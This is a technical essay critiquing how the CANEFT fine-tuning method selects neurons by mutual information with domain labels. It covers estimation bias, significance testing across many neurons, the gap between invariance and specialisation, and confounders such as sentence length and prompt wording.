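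Some estimators of mutual information don't use bins. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) used one based on the distances between neighbouring data points to compare neurons' scores across languages. A version for one continuous and one categorical variable would suit importance scores and domain labels. It takes more computation than counting, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it removes the arbitrary bin edges.

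### Why the estimate is usually too high

Even when a neuron's score is truly independent of the domain, an estimate from a finite sample is almost never exactly zero. Chance alone will put a few more law sentences than expected in one bin and a few more subtitles in another. Any such mismatch makes the estimate positive, and because it cannot go below zero, errors in different samples don't cancel out. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average excess for a table in which every cell can occur. With B bins, D domains and N examples, it is approximately

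(B − 1)(D − 1) / 2N nats

This is the bias of the estimate. Its size varies a great deal over plausible set-ups:

| Bins | Domains | Examples | Bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 0.097 |
| 400 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.43 |

The last row describes a plausible case, since one method for finding language neurons uses 400 bins. However, the formula is inaccurate for that row because only 2,000 examples are spread across 1,600 cells.

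The bias is negligible for CANEFT's 10,000 examples unless the number of bins was very large. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) mostly reports uncorrected estimates because its samples far outnumber the possible values. Repeating the neuron selection with 50 sentences per domain, however, would give an average estimate of about 0.1 bits for neurons that have no connection to the domain. In Bâ's motor insurance example, the true mutual information between a driver's age group and the severity of claims is 0.0097 nats, and an estimate from 100 records is expected to exceed it by 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

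The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias, which lowers the estimate in the worked example from 0.180 to 0.173 bits. Another is to shuffle the domain labels many times and subtract the average mutual information of the shuffled data. Neuroscientists use this method in *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision*, where the uncorrected estimate could keep rising as they added bins.

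Subtracting the formula works well only when there are many examples per cell. In the experiments of *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), it changed the estimate by 0.114 bits on average when the data were plentiful for the number of cells. When the data were scarce, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average and produced negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. Close agreement between repeated runs is poor evidence that an estimate is accurate. Across five random seeds, the uncorrected estimates varied by 0.148 bits with plentiful data but by only 0.025 bits with scarce data, where the bias was worst. Paninski had shown that the estimate has a large bias but a small variance until the examples far outnumber the bins.

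A bias that was the same for every neuron would not affect a ranking. But with shared bins, some neurons spread over all ten while others use only two, and the effective number of bins in the formula is the number a neuron actually uses. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, shows that this makes raw mutual information an unfair basis for comparison. Take two neurons with 200 examples from four domains:

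| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bins used | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated mutual information (nats) | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Expected from chance alone (nats) | 0.0075 | 0.0675 |
| Probability of a value this high by chance | 0.0002 | 0.23 |

Q has the higher raw estimate, but an independent neuron would give about the same value, while P's value is very unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting the bias ranks them correctly here, with 0.0425 nats for P and 0.0125 for Q. Steck argues that subtraction is not always enough, because chance values also vary more when there are more cells. Steck instead proposes √(2N × I) − √d, where I is in nats and d is (B − 1)(D − 1) for the bins in use. This gives 2.7 for P and 0.5 for Q.

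Paninski corrects the common claim that estimates of mutual information are always too high, noting that they can occasionally be too low if most combinations of bin and domain are impossible or very rare. This would apply to a neuron whose scores almost determine the domain, but that neuron would rank near the top anyway.

### Testing one neuron

The probabilities in the last row of the table come from the G-test, which checks whether an estimate is higher than chance would explain. The test statistic is

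G = 2N × I

with I in nats. If score and domain are independent and the sample is large enough, G follows a chi-square distribution with (B − 1)(D − 1) degrees of freedom. The worked example has 200 examples and 0.125 nats, so G is about 50, with 2 × 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. An independent neuron would have an average G of 2 and would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. The probability of reaching 50 is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so chance is not a credible explanation.

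The G-test needs no correction for bias because comparing the statistic with the chi-square distribution already allows for it. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which is exactly 2N times the expected excess. Bâ at one point recommends the corrected estimate for avoiding false positives, but later shows that the correction shifts the statistic and its threshold by the same amount, so the decision stays the same.

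The test result depends heavily on the number of examples. With 10 bins, four domains and 10,000 examples, a neuron passes at the 5% level if its mutual information is above 0.003 bits, which is far too little to help guess the domain. Most neurons in a real model could easily pass, because texts from different domains differ in many ways. But if the proportions in the worked example came from 20 examples instead of 200, G would be 5.0 and the neuron would fail, even though its estimated mutual information would still be 0.180 bits.

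A non-significant G-test is not evidence that a neuron is independent of the domain, because the sample may be too small to detect a dependence. It is better to choose a level of mutual information low enough to ignore, then check whether the data rule out higher values.

The chi-square approximation is unreliable when many cells are nearly empty. A permutation test avoids it by generating the chance distribution from the data:

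1. Compute the mutual information with the real domain labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, keeping each score where it is, and compute the mutual information again.
3. Repeat the shuffle m times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as high as the real one. Call this count b.
4. The p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The scores don't change during the test, so it requires only new counts, not further runs of the language model. Equal-count bins also work, provided their edges are computed from the pooled scores without using the labels.

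*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that omitting the added 1s has serious consequences. Without them, a neuron whose real value is higher than all 1,000 shuffled values has a p-value of zero, which implies that chance could not have produced the result. Adding them gives 1/1,001, because under independence the real labelling is as likely as any of the shuffled ones to give the highest value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) formally proves this and gives the conditions under which the formula is exact.

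*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* applied the same idea to biological neurons. It shuffled the labels 100 times for each cell, used the average shuffled value to estimate the bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its real value was higher than the largest shuffled one.

Shuffling the labels of individual examples assumes that the examples are independent. Sentences from the same contract or film share vocabulary and style, so treating them as independent makes the p-values too small. If the source document of each sentence is known, shuffling the labels of whole documents is safer. The G-test also makes p-values too small for such data, because it counts every sentence as a separate observation.

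### Testing 458,752 neurons at once

A 5% false-positive rate, though tolerable for a single neuron, is too high for testing every neuron in a model. If none of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B depended on the domain, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 22,900 as dependent, five times as many as the top 1% contains.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A neuron must then have a p-value below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. The neuron in the worked example would pass. But a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low, however strong the dependence, because that would take more than 9 million shuffles.

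Leaving out the added 1s would allow p-values of zero, which are below any threshold, but it would also produce false discoveries. Phipson and Smyth warn against it with an example from genetics. If 30,000 genes are all unrelated to the condition under study and each is tested with 1,000 shuffles, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero and survive any correction. Under the same conditions, 458,752 neurons would produce about 460 false discoveries.

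Most neuron studies can tolerate some false positives, since a list of several thousand neurons is still useful if a few percent of them are wrong. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. To keep this rate at or below q across M tests, the procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most q × i / M, and accepts every result up to that rank.

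Their example has 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attacks, with q at 0.05. The four lowest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0033, so it accepts only the first three. The new procedure also accepts the fourth, because its limit for that p-value is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.0133. None of the larger p-values is within its limit, so the procedure makes four discoveries. The fourth was the reduction in deaths, which was probably the most important result.

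The p-value limit rises as more results qualify, which makes permutation tests practical again. With 1,000 shuffles per neuron and q at 0.05, the procedure can accept neurons whose measured dependence exceeds that of every shuffle if there are at least about 9,200 of them. If there are fewer, the smallest p-value the test can produce is above the limit, and the test needs more shuffles.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but neurons scored on the same sentences are not independent, because one unusual sentence can affect thousands of them at once. One way to account for this is to apply each shuffled set of labels to all neurons together and record the highest mutual information any neuron reaches. A real value above 95% of these maxima is strong evidence of dependence, even though the neurons are correlated. 1,000 shuffles are enough. Like Bonferroni, this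 method aims to avoid even one false positive. It works best with a score like Steck's, because otherwise neurons that occupy many bins will set the threshold for all the others.

CANEFT ranks neurons instead of using any of these tests. Jiang and colleagues set γ so that the top 1% pass, which selects the same number of neurons whatever the data contain. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 4,600 intermediate neurons would pass whether 300,000 depended on the domain or none did. If none did, the cutoff would be about 0.0034 bits with 10 bins, four domains and 10,000 examples. Jiang and colleagues don't report the resulting value of γ, so readers can't compare it with this cutoff.

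A fixed percentage is a sensible choice for fine-tuning, where the aim is to train a set number of weights. A significance test would be a poor substitute because, with 10,000 examples, most of the model's neurons might pass it. P-values are no use for choosing among those neurons because, as Steck points out, they become numerically unstable when the dependence is strong. If the worked example had 10,000 examples in the same proportions, its p-value would be around 10⁻⁵⁴³, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the p-values of every neuron with a stronger dependence. It makes more sense to use a test to discard neurons whose mutual information could be due to chance, then rank the rest by their estimated mutual information. Running the selection separately on two halves of the examples and computing the Jaccard overlap of the two lists would show how much of the top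 1% depends on which sentences were sampled.

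## Does high mutual information mark invariant neurons or domain-specific ones?

High mutual information marks neurons whose importance depends on the domain, so a search for domain-invariant neurons should start with the lowest-ranked ones. CANEFT selects the highest-ranked neurons, even though Jiang and colleagues describe them as capturing domain-invariant mechanisms. These may still be good neurons to fine-tune, but that needs a separate argument, because high mutual information does not show that they are invariant.

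### What CANEFT's selection rule computes

Mutual information is the weighted average of the per-domain information I(d), which measures how far the scores in domain d depart from the pooled scores. I(d) is never negative, and it is zero only when the domain's scores have the same distribution as the pooled scores. Bonmati, Bardera and colleagues (2018) point out that it is never negative in *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory*, where they call the same quantity mutual surprise.

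Equation 10 in CANEFT needs one such value per domain, which equation 9 does not supply. But Jiang and colleagues explain that the mutual information has to reach γ in every domain, and their introduction mentions computing it between each neuron and each domain. The most natural reconstruction is therefore

min over d of I(d) ≥ γ

Jiang and colleagues want to avoid neurons with high mutual information for a single domain, which they expect to add noise and cause overfitting. Taking the minimum penalizes these neurons, but it also excludes every neuron that behaves identically in all domains, because I(d) is then zero for every domain and falls below any positive threshold γ.

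### Four neurons

Suppose there are four equally common domains (law, medicine, IT and subtitles) and only two bins, high and low. Four new hypothetical neurons differ in how often their score is high:

| | Law | Medicine | IT | Subtitles | Mutual information (bits) | Lowest per-domain information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
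| Neuron C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.168 |
| Neuron D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

For neuron C, the pooled chance of a high score is 0.3. The per-domain information for law is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7), or 1.146 bits. For each of the other three domains, it is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.168 bits. The average of the four is 0.412 bits. For neuron D, the pooled chance is 0.5, and the chance in every domain differs from that by the same amount.

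The rule ranks D first, although D is rarely important in IT or subtitles. It also gives A, the only neuron of the four that is both invariant and useful, the same value as B, which is never important. For any γ between 0.168 and 0.531, the rule would select only D.

Neuron D has high mutual information because low scores are as informative as high ones. Its per-domain information for subtitles is 0.531 bits because its score there is usually low, which sets subtitles apart from the pool. Jiang and colleagues treat high mutual information in every domain as a sign of high relevance to translation in every domain, but a neuron can have high mutual information in every domain without being highly relevant in all of them.

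A two-valued response has the highest mutual information with the domain when it splits the domains evenly. In *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission*, Miner, Wörgötter and colleagues (2021) note that a simulated nerve cell that either fires or stays silent carries at most 1 bit about the stimulus, and that it reaches this maximum when it fires in half of the cases. A cell that always responds to one of five stimuli and never to the others carries less. They put this at 0.46 bits, but that figure omits the term for silence, and their full formula gives 0.72.

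With more than two bins, a neuron reaches the highest possible value when its score identifies the domain with certainty. Suppose a neuron always scores 0.1 on subtitles, 0.2 on IT, 0.4 on medicine and 0.8 on law, with a separate bin for each score. Its per-domain information is 2 bits in every domain, which is the maximum for four equally common domains. The reconstructed rule therefore treats this neuron as ideally consensus-aligned, even though its score perfectly distinguishes the domains.

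### Would another reading of the rule help?

Because equation 10 needs reconstruction, we should check whether any of at least three other candidate per-domain quantities would rank the neurons differently.

Bonmati and colleagues also describe mutual predictability, which is the entropy of the pooled scores minus the entropy of the scores in one domain. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* uses stimulus-specific information, which would here measure how much the scores from one domain reduce uncertainty about the domain on average. One could also replace the four-way domain label with a yes-or-no label, such as law or not law, and compute the ordinary mutual information for each domain in turn. The lowest values across the four domains, in bits, are:

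| Quantity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-domain information | 0 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.531 |
| Mutual predictability | 0 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.531 |
| Stimulus-specific information | 0 | 0 | 0.304 | 0.531 |
| One domain against the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.172 |

D comes first in every row, and A and B are always tied at zero. Total mutual information gives the same order, so the ranking here doesn't depend on whether CANEFT's code takes the minimum.

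Neuroscientists usually interpret these quantities in the opposite way to Jiang and colleagues. The retinal study uses stimulus-specific information to measure how sensitive cells are to the direction of motion. In the simulations by Miner and colleagues, high mutual information went along with specialization. Most cells at first responded to no stimulus and carried no information about the stimulus. After training, nearly every cell responded mainly to one of the five stimuli and carried about 0.5 bits.

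### The case for training these neurons anyway

CANEFT doesn't need invariant neurons to work well. Jiang and colleagues want neurons that help with translation in general and also respond to the peculiarities of each domain. The neuron that scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would fit that description well if all four scores counted as important. Retraining it could plausibly improve translation in every domain, and its different behaviour in each might let the model treat legal and medical terms differently.

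Keeping domain-dependent information has some theoretical support. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) argues that a model restricted to domain-invariant information predicts worse than one that also uses domain-specific features related to the correct answer. The paper assumes that such features exist. It also accepts that some of them may be redundant in a domain the model has not seen, which weakens its argument as an explanation for better translation of the Koran.

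CANEFT's importance filter answers the objection that mutual information can't distinguish neuron A from neuron B. The method computes mutual information only for neurons it has already identified as relevant to translation, so the filter should already have removed a useless neuron like B.

It doesn't help A, though. Even the strictest filter, which passes only neurons with mostly high scores in every domain, would pass both A and a neuron E whose chance of a high score is 0.95 in law and medicine and 0.6 in IT and subtitles. E has 0.141 bits of mutual information and a minimum of 0.110, while A still has zero. However strict the filter is, an independent neuron ranks last among those that pass, and CANEFT would select it only if the filter left too few other neurons to fill the 1% quota.

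Jiang and colleagues don't give a cutoff for the filter, so it's unclear how many neurons pass it. Considerably more than 1% must pass, because they also tried fine-tuning the top 1% by importance alone, and this lowered BLEU by 4.5 to 10.3 points across the four German-to-English training domains. The mutual information step therefore changes the selection a great deal, apparently for the better.

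One possible reason domain-dependent neurons would be better to train is that training them interferes less with other domains. If neuron D has little effect on subtitles, then changing its weights to improve legal translation should do little damage to subtitles. This would sensibly explain the results, but it attributes them to specialization, so C should be an even better neuron to train than D. Taking the minimum across domains would then be a mistake.

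A direct test would be to fine-tune three equally large groups of neurons that all pass the same importance filter: those with the highest mutual information, those with the lowest, and a random sample. Domain dependence would be the useful property if the highest group performed best, and invariance would be if the lowest group did. Jiang and colleagues compared their neurons with random ones, the most important ones, and neurons from a method for finding domain-specific neurons. They didn't compare them with important neurons of low mutual information, so their results can't show that invariance is what helped.

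The analogy behind the name "consensus-aligned" also conflicts with how mutual information behaves. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from a neuroscience study in which people's brain activity became more alike after they had reached a consensus through conversation. A comparable measure for neurons would rise as the domains became more alike, whereas mutual information falls.

### Methods that minimize mutual information

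Research on domain generalization, which trains models to work in domains they have not seen, normally treats mutual information with the domain label as something to reduce. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, summarize the common objective as

maximize I(Z, Y) − λ × I(Z, A)

Z is the model's internal representation of an input, Y is the correct answer, A is the domain, and λ sets the weight on invariance. The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalizes information about the domain.

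Both terms are necessary because a representation that is the same for every input carries no information about the domain, but none about the answer either. Li, Shen and colleagues make this point about their own version of the objective. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) plots the two quantities against each other. A constant representation is at the corner with neither kind of information, and the ideal corner has full information about the answer and none about the domain. If importance stands in for information about the answer, neuron B is in the constant corner and neuron A is close to the ideal one. Ranking neurons by high mutual information with the domain favors those far from both corners.

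Recent studies follow the same approach:

- *MEASURE* (2025), a method for identifying sleep stages from recordings of different people, adds the mutual information between representation and domain to the loss, so that training reduces it.
- *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports both quantities on C-MAPSS, a dataset of simulated aircraft engines. The raw inputs had 0.82 for the domain and 0.22 for the task. Its method reached 0.28 and 0.66.

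Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, work with language models but minimize a different quantity. They combine several language models into a system where one shared module processes every input and each specialized module processes one cluster of inputs. Training reduces the mutual information between the hidden states of the shared module and those of the specialized ones, which should leave the shared module with knowledge common to all domains. This quantity does not include the domain label, so the shared and specialized modules could have independent hidden states within each domain while the shared module still carried information about which domain an input came from.

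The standard objective can be too strict, because it penalises any dependence between the representation and the domain. Suppose one domain contains mostly positive reviews and another mostly negative ones. A representation that captures the sentiment perfectly must then reveal something about the domain. Li, Shen and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with I(Y, D | Z), which is zero if the domain D gives no further information about the answer Y once the representation Z is known. On a test with coloured digits, ordinary training reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains but only 11% in the test domain. Their full method, which also includes a term that compresses the representation, reached 74% in the test domain. Accuracy there was still 70% without the domain penalty and 67% without the compression term, so either one alone gave most of the gain.

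Translation has a similar problem. Legal text contains more legal terms, so a neuron that helps translate them will matter more often in law, even if it does the same thing wherever they occur. Its mutual information would be above zero because the domains contain different words. Mutual information alone can't distinguish this neuron from one that processes the same words differently in different domains.

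### Using domain information to change the domain

Another line of research ranks neurons by domain information and treats the highest-ranked ones as domain-specific. Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022), in *IDANI*, apply a classifier trained in one domain, such as airline reviews, to another, such as DVD reviews. They don't retrain the classifier. Instead, they edit the highest-ranked neurons in its representation of each DVD review to make the representation more like that of an airline review.

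Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of the last layer of BERT, an older language model, so they are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used for CANEFT. The method has three steps:

1. Rank the neurons by how much they reveal about the domain. One version uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict the domain, and the other uses the difference between a neuron's average activations in the two domains.
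2. For each of the top k neurons, add a multiple of that difference to the activation, to move it toward the original domain.
3. Pass the edited representation to the unchanged classifier.

A multiple of 1 would close the gap between the two averages. The default multiple for the top neuron is 8, which pushes that neuron far past the average of the original domain. Lower-ranked neurons get smaller multiples.

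Antverg and colleagues tested 52 pairs of domains. With default settings and the ranking by averages, performance improved in 21 pairs, fell in 9 and did not clearly change in 22, for an average gain of 0.25 points. With the best settings for each pair, it improved in 51 pairs, by 1.77 points on average. That second figure overstates the gain because the researchers chose the settings using the test results. One option was to edit nothing, so the best settings could never do worse than the original classifier.

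The words that benefited most from editing are better evidence that the neurons carry domain information. When moving from airline reviews to DVD reviews, these words included "terrorist" and "kidnapped", which are negative in an airline review but may only describe the plot in a film review. Editing too many neurons harmed results for this pair of domains, probably because it also changed information unrelated to the domain.

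IDANI ranks neurons by activation and CANEFT by importance, so their rankings can differ. For example, a neuron may be equally active in law and subtitles but have a larger gradient in law, where the model is less certain. The comparison is still useful because both methods select the neurons that differ most between domains. Antverg and colleagues interpret these neurons as where domain information is located, while Jiang and colleagues interpret them as evidence of what the domains have in common. The first interpretation fits the statistic much better.

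### What a rule for independence would require

A rule for finding domain-invariant neurons should require both high importance in every domain and low mutual information with the domain label. Low mutual information alone would admit B, and high importance alone would admit E.

Invariance also needs a workable definition in terms of the data. Yan and colleagues' definition, for example, is impossible to meet as written. It requires a neuron's average activation to be clearly above the pooled average in both domains, or clearly below it in both, but the pooled average always lies between the two domain averages.

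A non-significant G-test is not evidence of independence, so showing that a neuron has low mutual information requires a separate test. An equivalence test assumes that the mutual information is at least some limit ε, and classifies it as low only if the data make this assumption implausible.

Suppose ε is 0.01 bits. With two bins and four equally common domains, this allows a chance of a high score of 0.9 in two domains and about 0.82 in the other two. If the true value were exactly ε, the statistic G would approximately follow a noncentral chi-square distribution, a version of the chi-square distribution for cases where a dependence exists. With 200 examples, G would fall below 0.84 only 5% of the time, so a neuron has to stay below 0.84 to pass. With 10,000 examples, the limit is about 104. The ordinary test finds a dependence whenever G exceeds 7.81. The two tests can disagree in both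 directions:

| Observed share of high scores | Examples | G | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 200 | 4.0 | No dependence found | Fails |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 | 10,000 | 10.2 | Dependent | Passes |

The first neuron differs more between domains, but the ordinary test would treat it as apparently independent of domain. The second neuron has a real but tiny dependence on domain, and a search for invariant neurons can reasonably ignore that dependence.

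The equivalence test needs plenty of data. With 200 examples, only about 16% of truly independent neurons would pass, because G usually exceeds 0.84 by chance. With 10,000 examples, nearly all would pass. The importance condition should use the lower end of a confidence interval in each domain, because a share of 0.80 from 50 law sentences could easily come from a neuron whose true share is 0.7.

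Even with enough data, the rule might return very few neurons. Zhao and colleagues show that when answer and domain are related, as they are in translation, it may be impossible to keep full information about the answer and none about the domain. If nearly every important neuron exceeded ε, one could raise ε and take the important neurons that depend least on the domain. These would be a reasonable set to fine-tune and compare with CANEFT's, though "least domain-dependent" would describe them more accurately than "domain-invariant".

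## Could the dependence come from something other than the domain?

Mutual information measures whether a neuron's scores vary with the domain label, but it can't identify the cause. Legal texts and subtitles also differ in sentence length, difficulty, vocabulary and, in CANEFT, the wording of the prompt. Any of these differences could give a neuron high mutual information even if it has the same function in both domains, and a search for invariant neurons would then wrongly reject it.

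### Length and difficulty

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) assembled the German-English collection behind CANEFT's dataset. Their law sentences averaged 25.3 words, compared with 12.9 in medicine, 9.0 in IT and 8.2 in subtitles. CANEFT uses a later version from *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, for which Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) removed many duplicates, so its averages may differ somewhat.

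Because CANEFT's loss is a sum over tokens, a longer translation tends to increase the gradient for every neuron. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that the size of the gradient falls roughly as 1/log T when the loss is averaged over T tokens. A summed loss is T times the average, so its gradient should grow roughly as T/log T. If we treat words as tokens, this would make gradients about twice as large for law as for subtitles.

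Averaging the loss would not solve the problem, because by the same rule gradients would then be about 1.5 times larger for subtitles. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training examples by their gradients, had this bias when it used an averaged loss and unscaled gradients. It picked much shorter examples, which trained the model less well than examples picked after scaling all gradients to the same size. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) also found smaller gradients for longer answers throughout the fine-tuning of a Llama 2 model, so it rescales them.

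These three papers measure gradients with respect to the model's weights, but the importance score uses gradients with respect to activations, so the factors of 2 and 1.5 are only a guide. Much also depends on how CANEFT combines a neuron's values across tokens, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify. Averaging the values would cancel part of the growth with length.

Difficulty has a similar effect. Gradients shrink when the model is already confident, so harder text tends to raise most neurons' importance scores together. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reached 38.3 BLEU on law and 48.1 on IT before any fine-tuning. BLEU is an imperfect guide to difficulty across domains, but law text may well be harder as well as longer, and both would then raise its importance scores.

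### When every score triples

Suppose a model has only three neurons, and each scores exactly three times higher on every law sentence than on every subtitle:

| | Score, subtitles | Score, law | Rank, subtitles | Rank, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

With fine enough bins, any one of these scores identifies the domain with certainty. If the two domains are equally common, each neuron's score has 1 bit of mutual information with the domain, the maximum, even though the neurons' relative importance is the same in both domains. Replacing each score with the neuron's rank within its sentence reduces the mutual information to zero. So does dividing each score by the sentence's total, which gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 in both domains.

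CANEFT could have included this kind of normalisation with almost no extra computation. The main drawback of normalising is that it changes what invariance means, because it keeps only relative importance. If every neuron really did matter more for law, normalisation would hide that.

Dividing by the total can also create dependence where there was none. If neuron 3's score rose to 0.50 in law and the other two neurons kept their subtitle scores, neuron 1's share would fall from 0.125 to about 0.02. Ranks avoid this here, but they miss the real change in neuron 3, which already ranked first. Dividing by the median is a reasonable compromise in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, since a few extreme scores barely move the median. If length or difficulty affects some layers more than others, each layer has to have its own divisor.

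### Prompts and answer formats

CANEFT's instructions name the domain, for example by describing the model as specializing in German-to-English translation "in the IT domain". A neuron could therefore have high mutual information with the domain because it responds to the word "IT" in the instruction, or to that word's later effects, without responding differently to the sentence being translated.

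Instructions can be easy to detect in a model's activations. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) asked models to judge answers in several response formats, such as yes/no or true/false. When the prompt specified the format first, a linear classifier could identify it from the activations before the model began its response. The classifier scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

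Using the same prompt for every domain would solve this, but the model would then run under different conditions from those in which CANEFT uses it. A more informative design would pair each sentence with all four domain prompts, including the three wrong ones. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label, but it would take four times as many runs, and some inputs would be odd.

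The prompt can also confound the results without naming the domain. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons specific to academic subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities. In a pilot, they gave the models full multiple-choice questions. The representations at the final token clustered by the answer letter the model was about to predict, not by subject. For the main experiment, they removed the answer choices and the word "Answer:", and averaged activations over all tokens of the question.

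Answer letters are a confounder only if some letters are more common in one subject than in another. If every subject had the same mix of letters, the clustering would instead add noise and hide real differences between subjects. Both problems are good reasons to remove the answer choices. Armstrong and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was.

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested format more thoroughly. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, so that they could vary task and format independently, and compared the directions of the gradients in eight models. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity was about zero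 when the benchmark was the same but the type of format differed. Importance scores use the size of a gradient and not its direction, so this doesn't prove that format changes any particular neuron's score. But it fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the top-ranked neurons for the same content differ a great deal between formats.

Format is a minor concern for CANEFT, where every example is a translation, but a larger one for *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, which compares multiple-choice questions in law and medicine with mathematics problems that the model solves in steps. Neurons that appear to distinguish law from mathematics might partly be distinguishing multiple choice from longer answers. The paper suggests that the layers where it finds influential neurons may depend on the format and length of the input.

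### Is vocabulary a confounder or part of the domain?

Words differ sharply between translation domains. *The Highs and Lows of Simple Lexical Domain Adaptation Approaches* (2021) found that subtitles and the Koran each shared only 22 to 25% of their vocabulary with medical text, counting words that occurred at least 20 times. In *EnSiTa*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared ten domains of English text using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence ranged from 0.12 for the most similar pairs to 0.40 for the most different, with subtitles far from health, government and Wikipedia text. For two equally common domains, this divergence equals the mutual information between a word and its domain, so a neuron that responds to particular words can carry some of that information about the domain.

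The dependence can also come from style. When Aharoni and Goldberg grouped sentences by their BERT representations, without using the domain labels, the groups matched the labels for about 88% of sentences. The mismatches often had an obvious cause. More than half of the sentences wrongly placed in the IT group contained numbers. Of those wrongly placed in the subtitles group, 61% contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40% of all sentences. A neuron that seems specific to subtitles might therefore respond to questions in any domain.

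Whether to control for such differences depends on what "domain" means. Koehn and Knowles define a domain as a corpus from a specific source, which may differ from others in topic, genre, style or formality, and Ranathunga and colleagues adopt the same definition. Under this definition, vocabulary and style are part of the domain, so removing every difference in wording would also remove the domains being compared. Prompt wording is not part of the domain, because the experimenter adds it. Sentence length is harder to classify. Long sentences are typical of legislation, but a neuron whose score rises only because the loss has more terms has no special connection to law.

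Translation direction would be a much simpler confounder. CANEFT's German-to-English and Chinese-to-English experiments have no domains in common, so if they were pooled, each domain label would correspond to only one source language. Ranking neurons separately for each direction prevents this, although Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they did so. But comparing the two rankings wouldn't separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the domains.

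### Comparing similar sentences

Matching removes a confounder by comparing only similar examples, such as equal numbers of law and subtitle sentences in each range of lengths. Suppose a neuron's score is high for 90% of long sentences and 10% of short ones, whatever the domain:

| | Long sentences | Of these, high score | Short sentences | Of these, high score | All high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
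| Law | 80 | 72 | 20 | 2 | 74 |
| Subtitles | 20 | 18 | 80 | 8 | 26 |

Over all 200 sentences, the mutual information between score and domain is 0.173 bits. Among long sentences alone it is zero, and the same is true among short ones. The *conditional mutual information* is the average over such groups:

I(S; D | C) = Σ p(c) × I(S; D | C = c)

S is the binned score, D is the domain, C is the group (here, long or short), and p(c) is the share of examples in group c. The conditional mutual information is zero here, so length fully explains the dependence.

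Conditional mutual information needs more data because grouping the examples multiplies the estimate's upward bias by the number of groups, provided that every group has enough examples of each domain. With 10 bins, four domains and 10,000 examples, the bias is 0.002 bits without grouping. Combining five ranges of length with five of loss makes 25 groups and raises the bias to about 0.05 bits, which could easily hide a small dependence.

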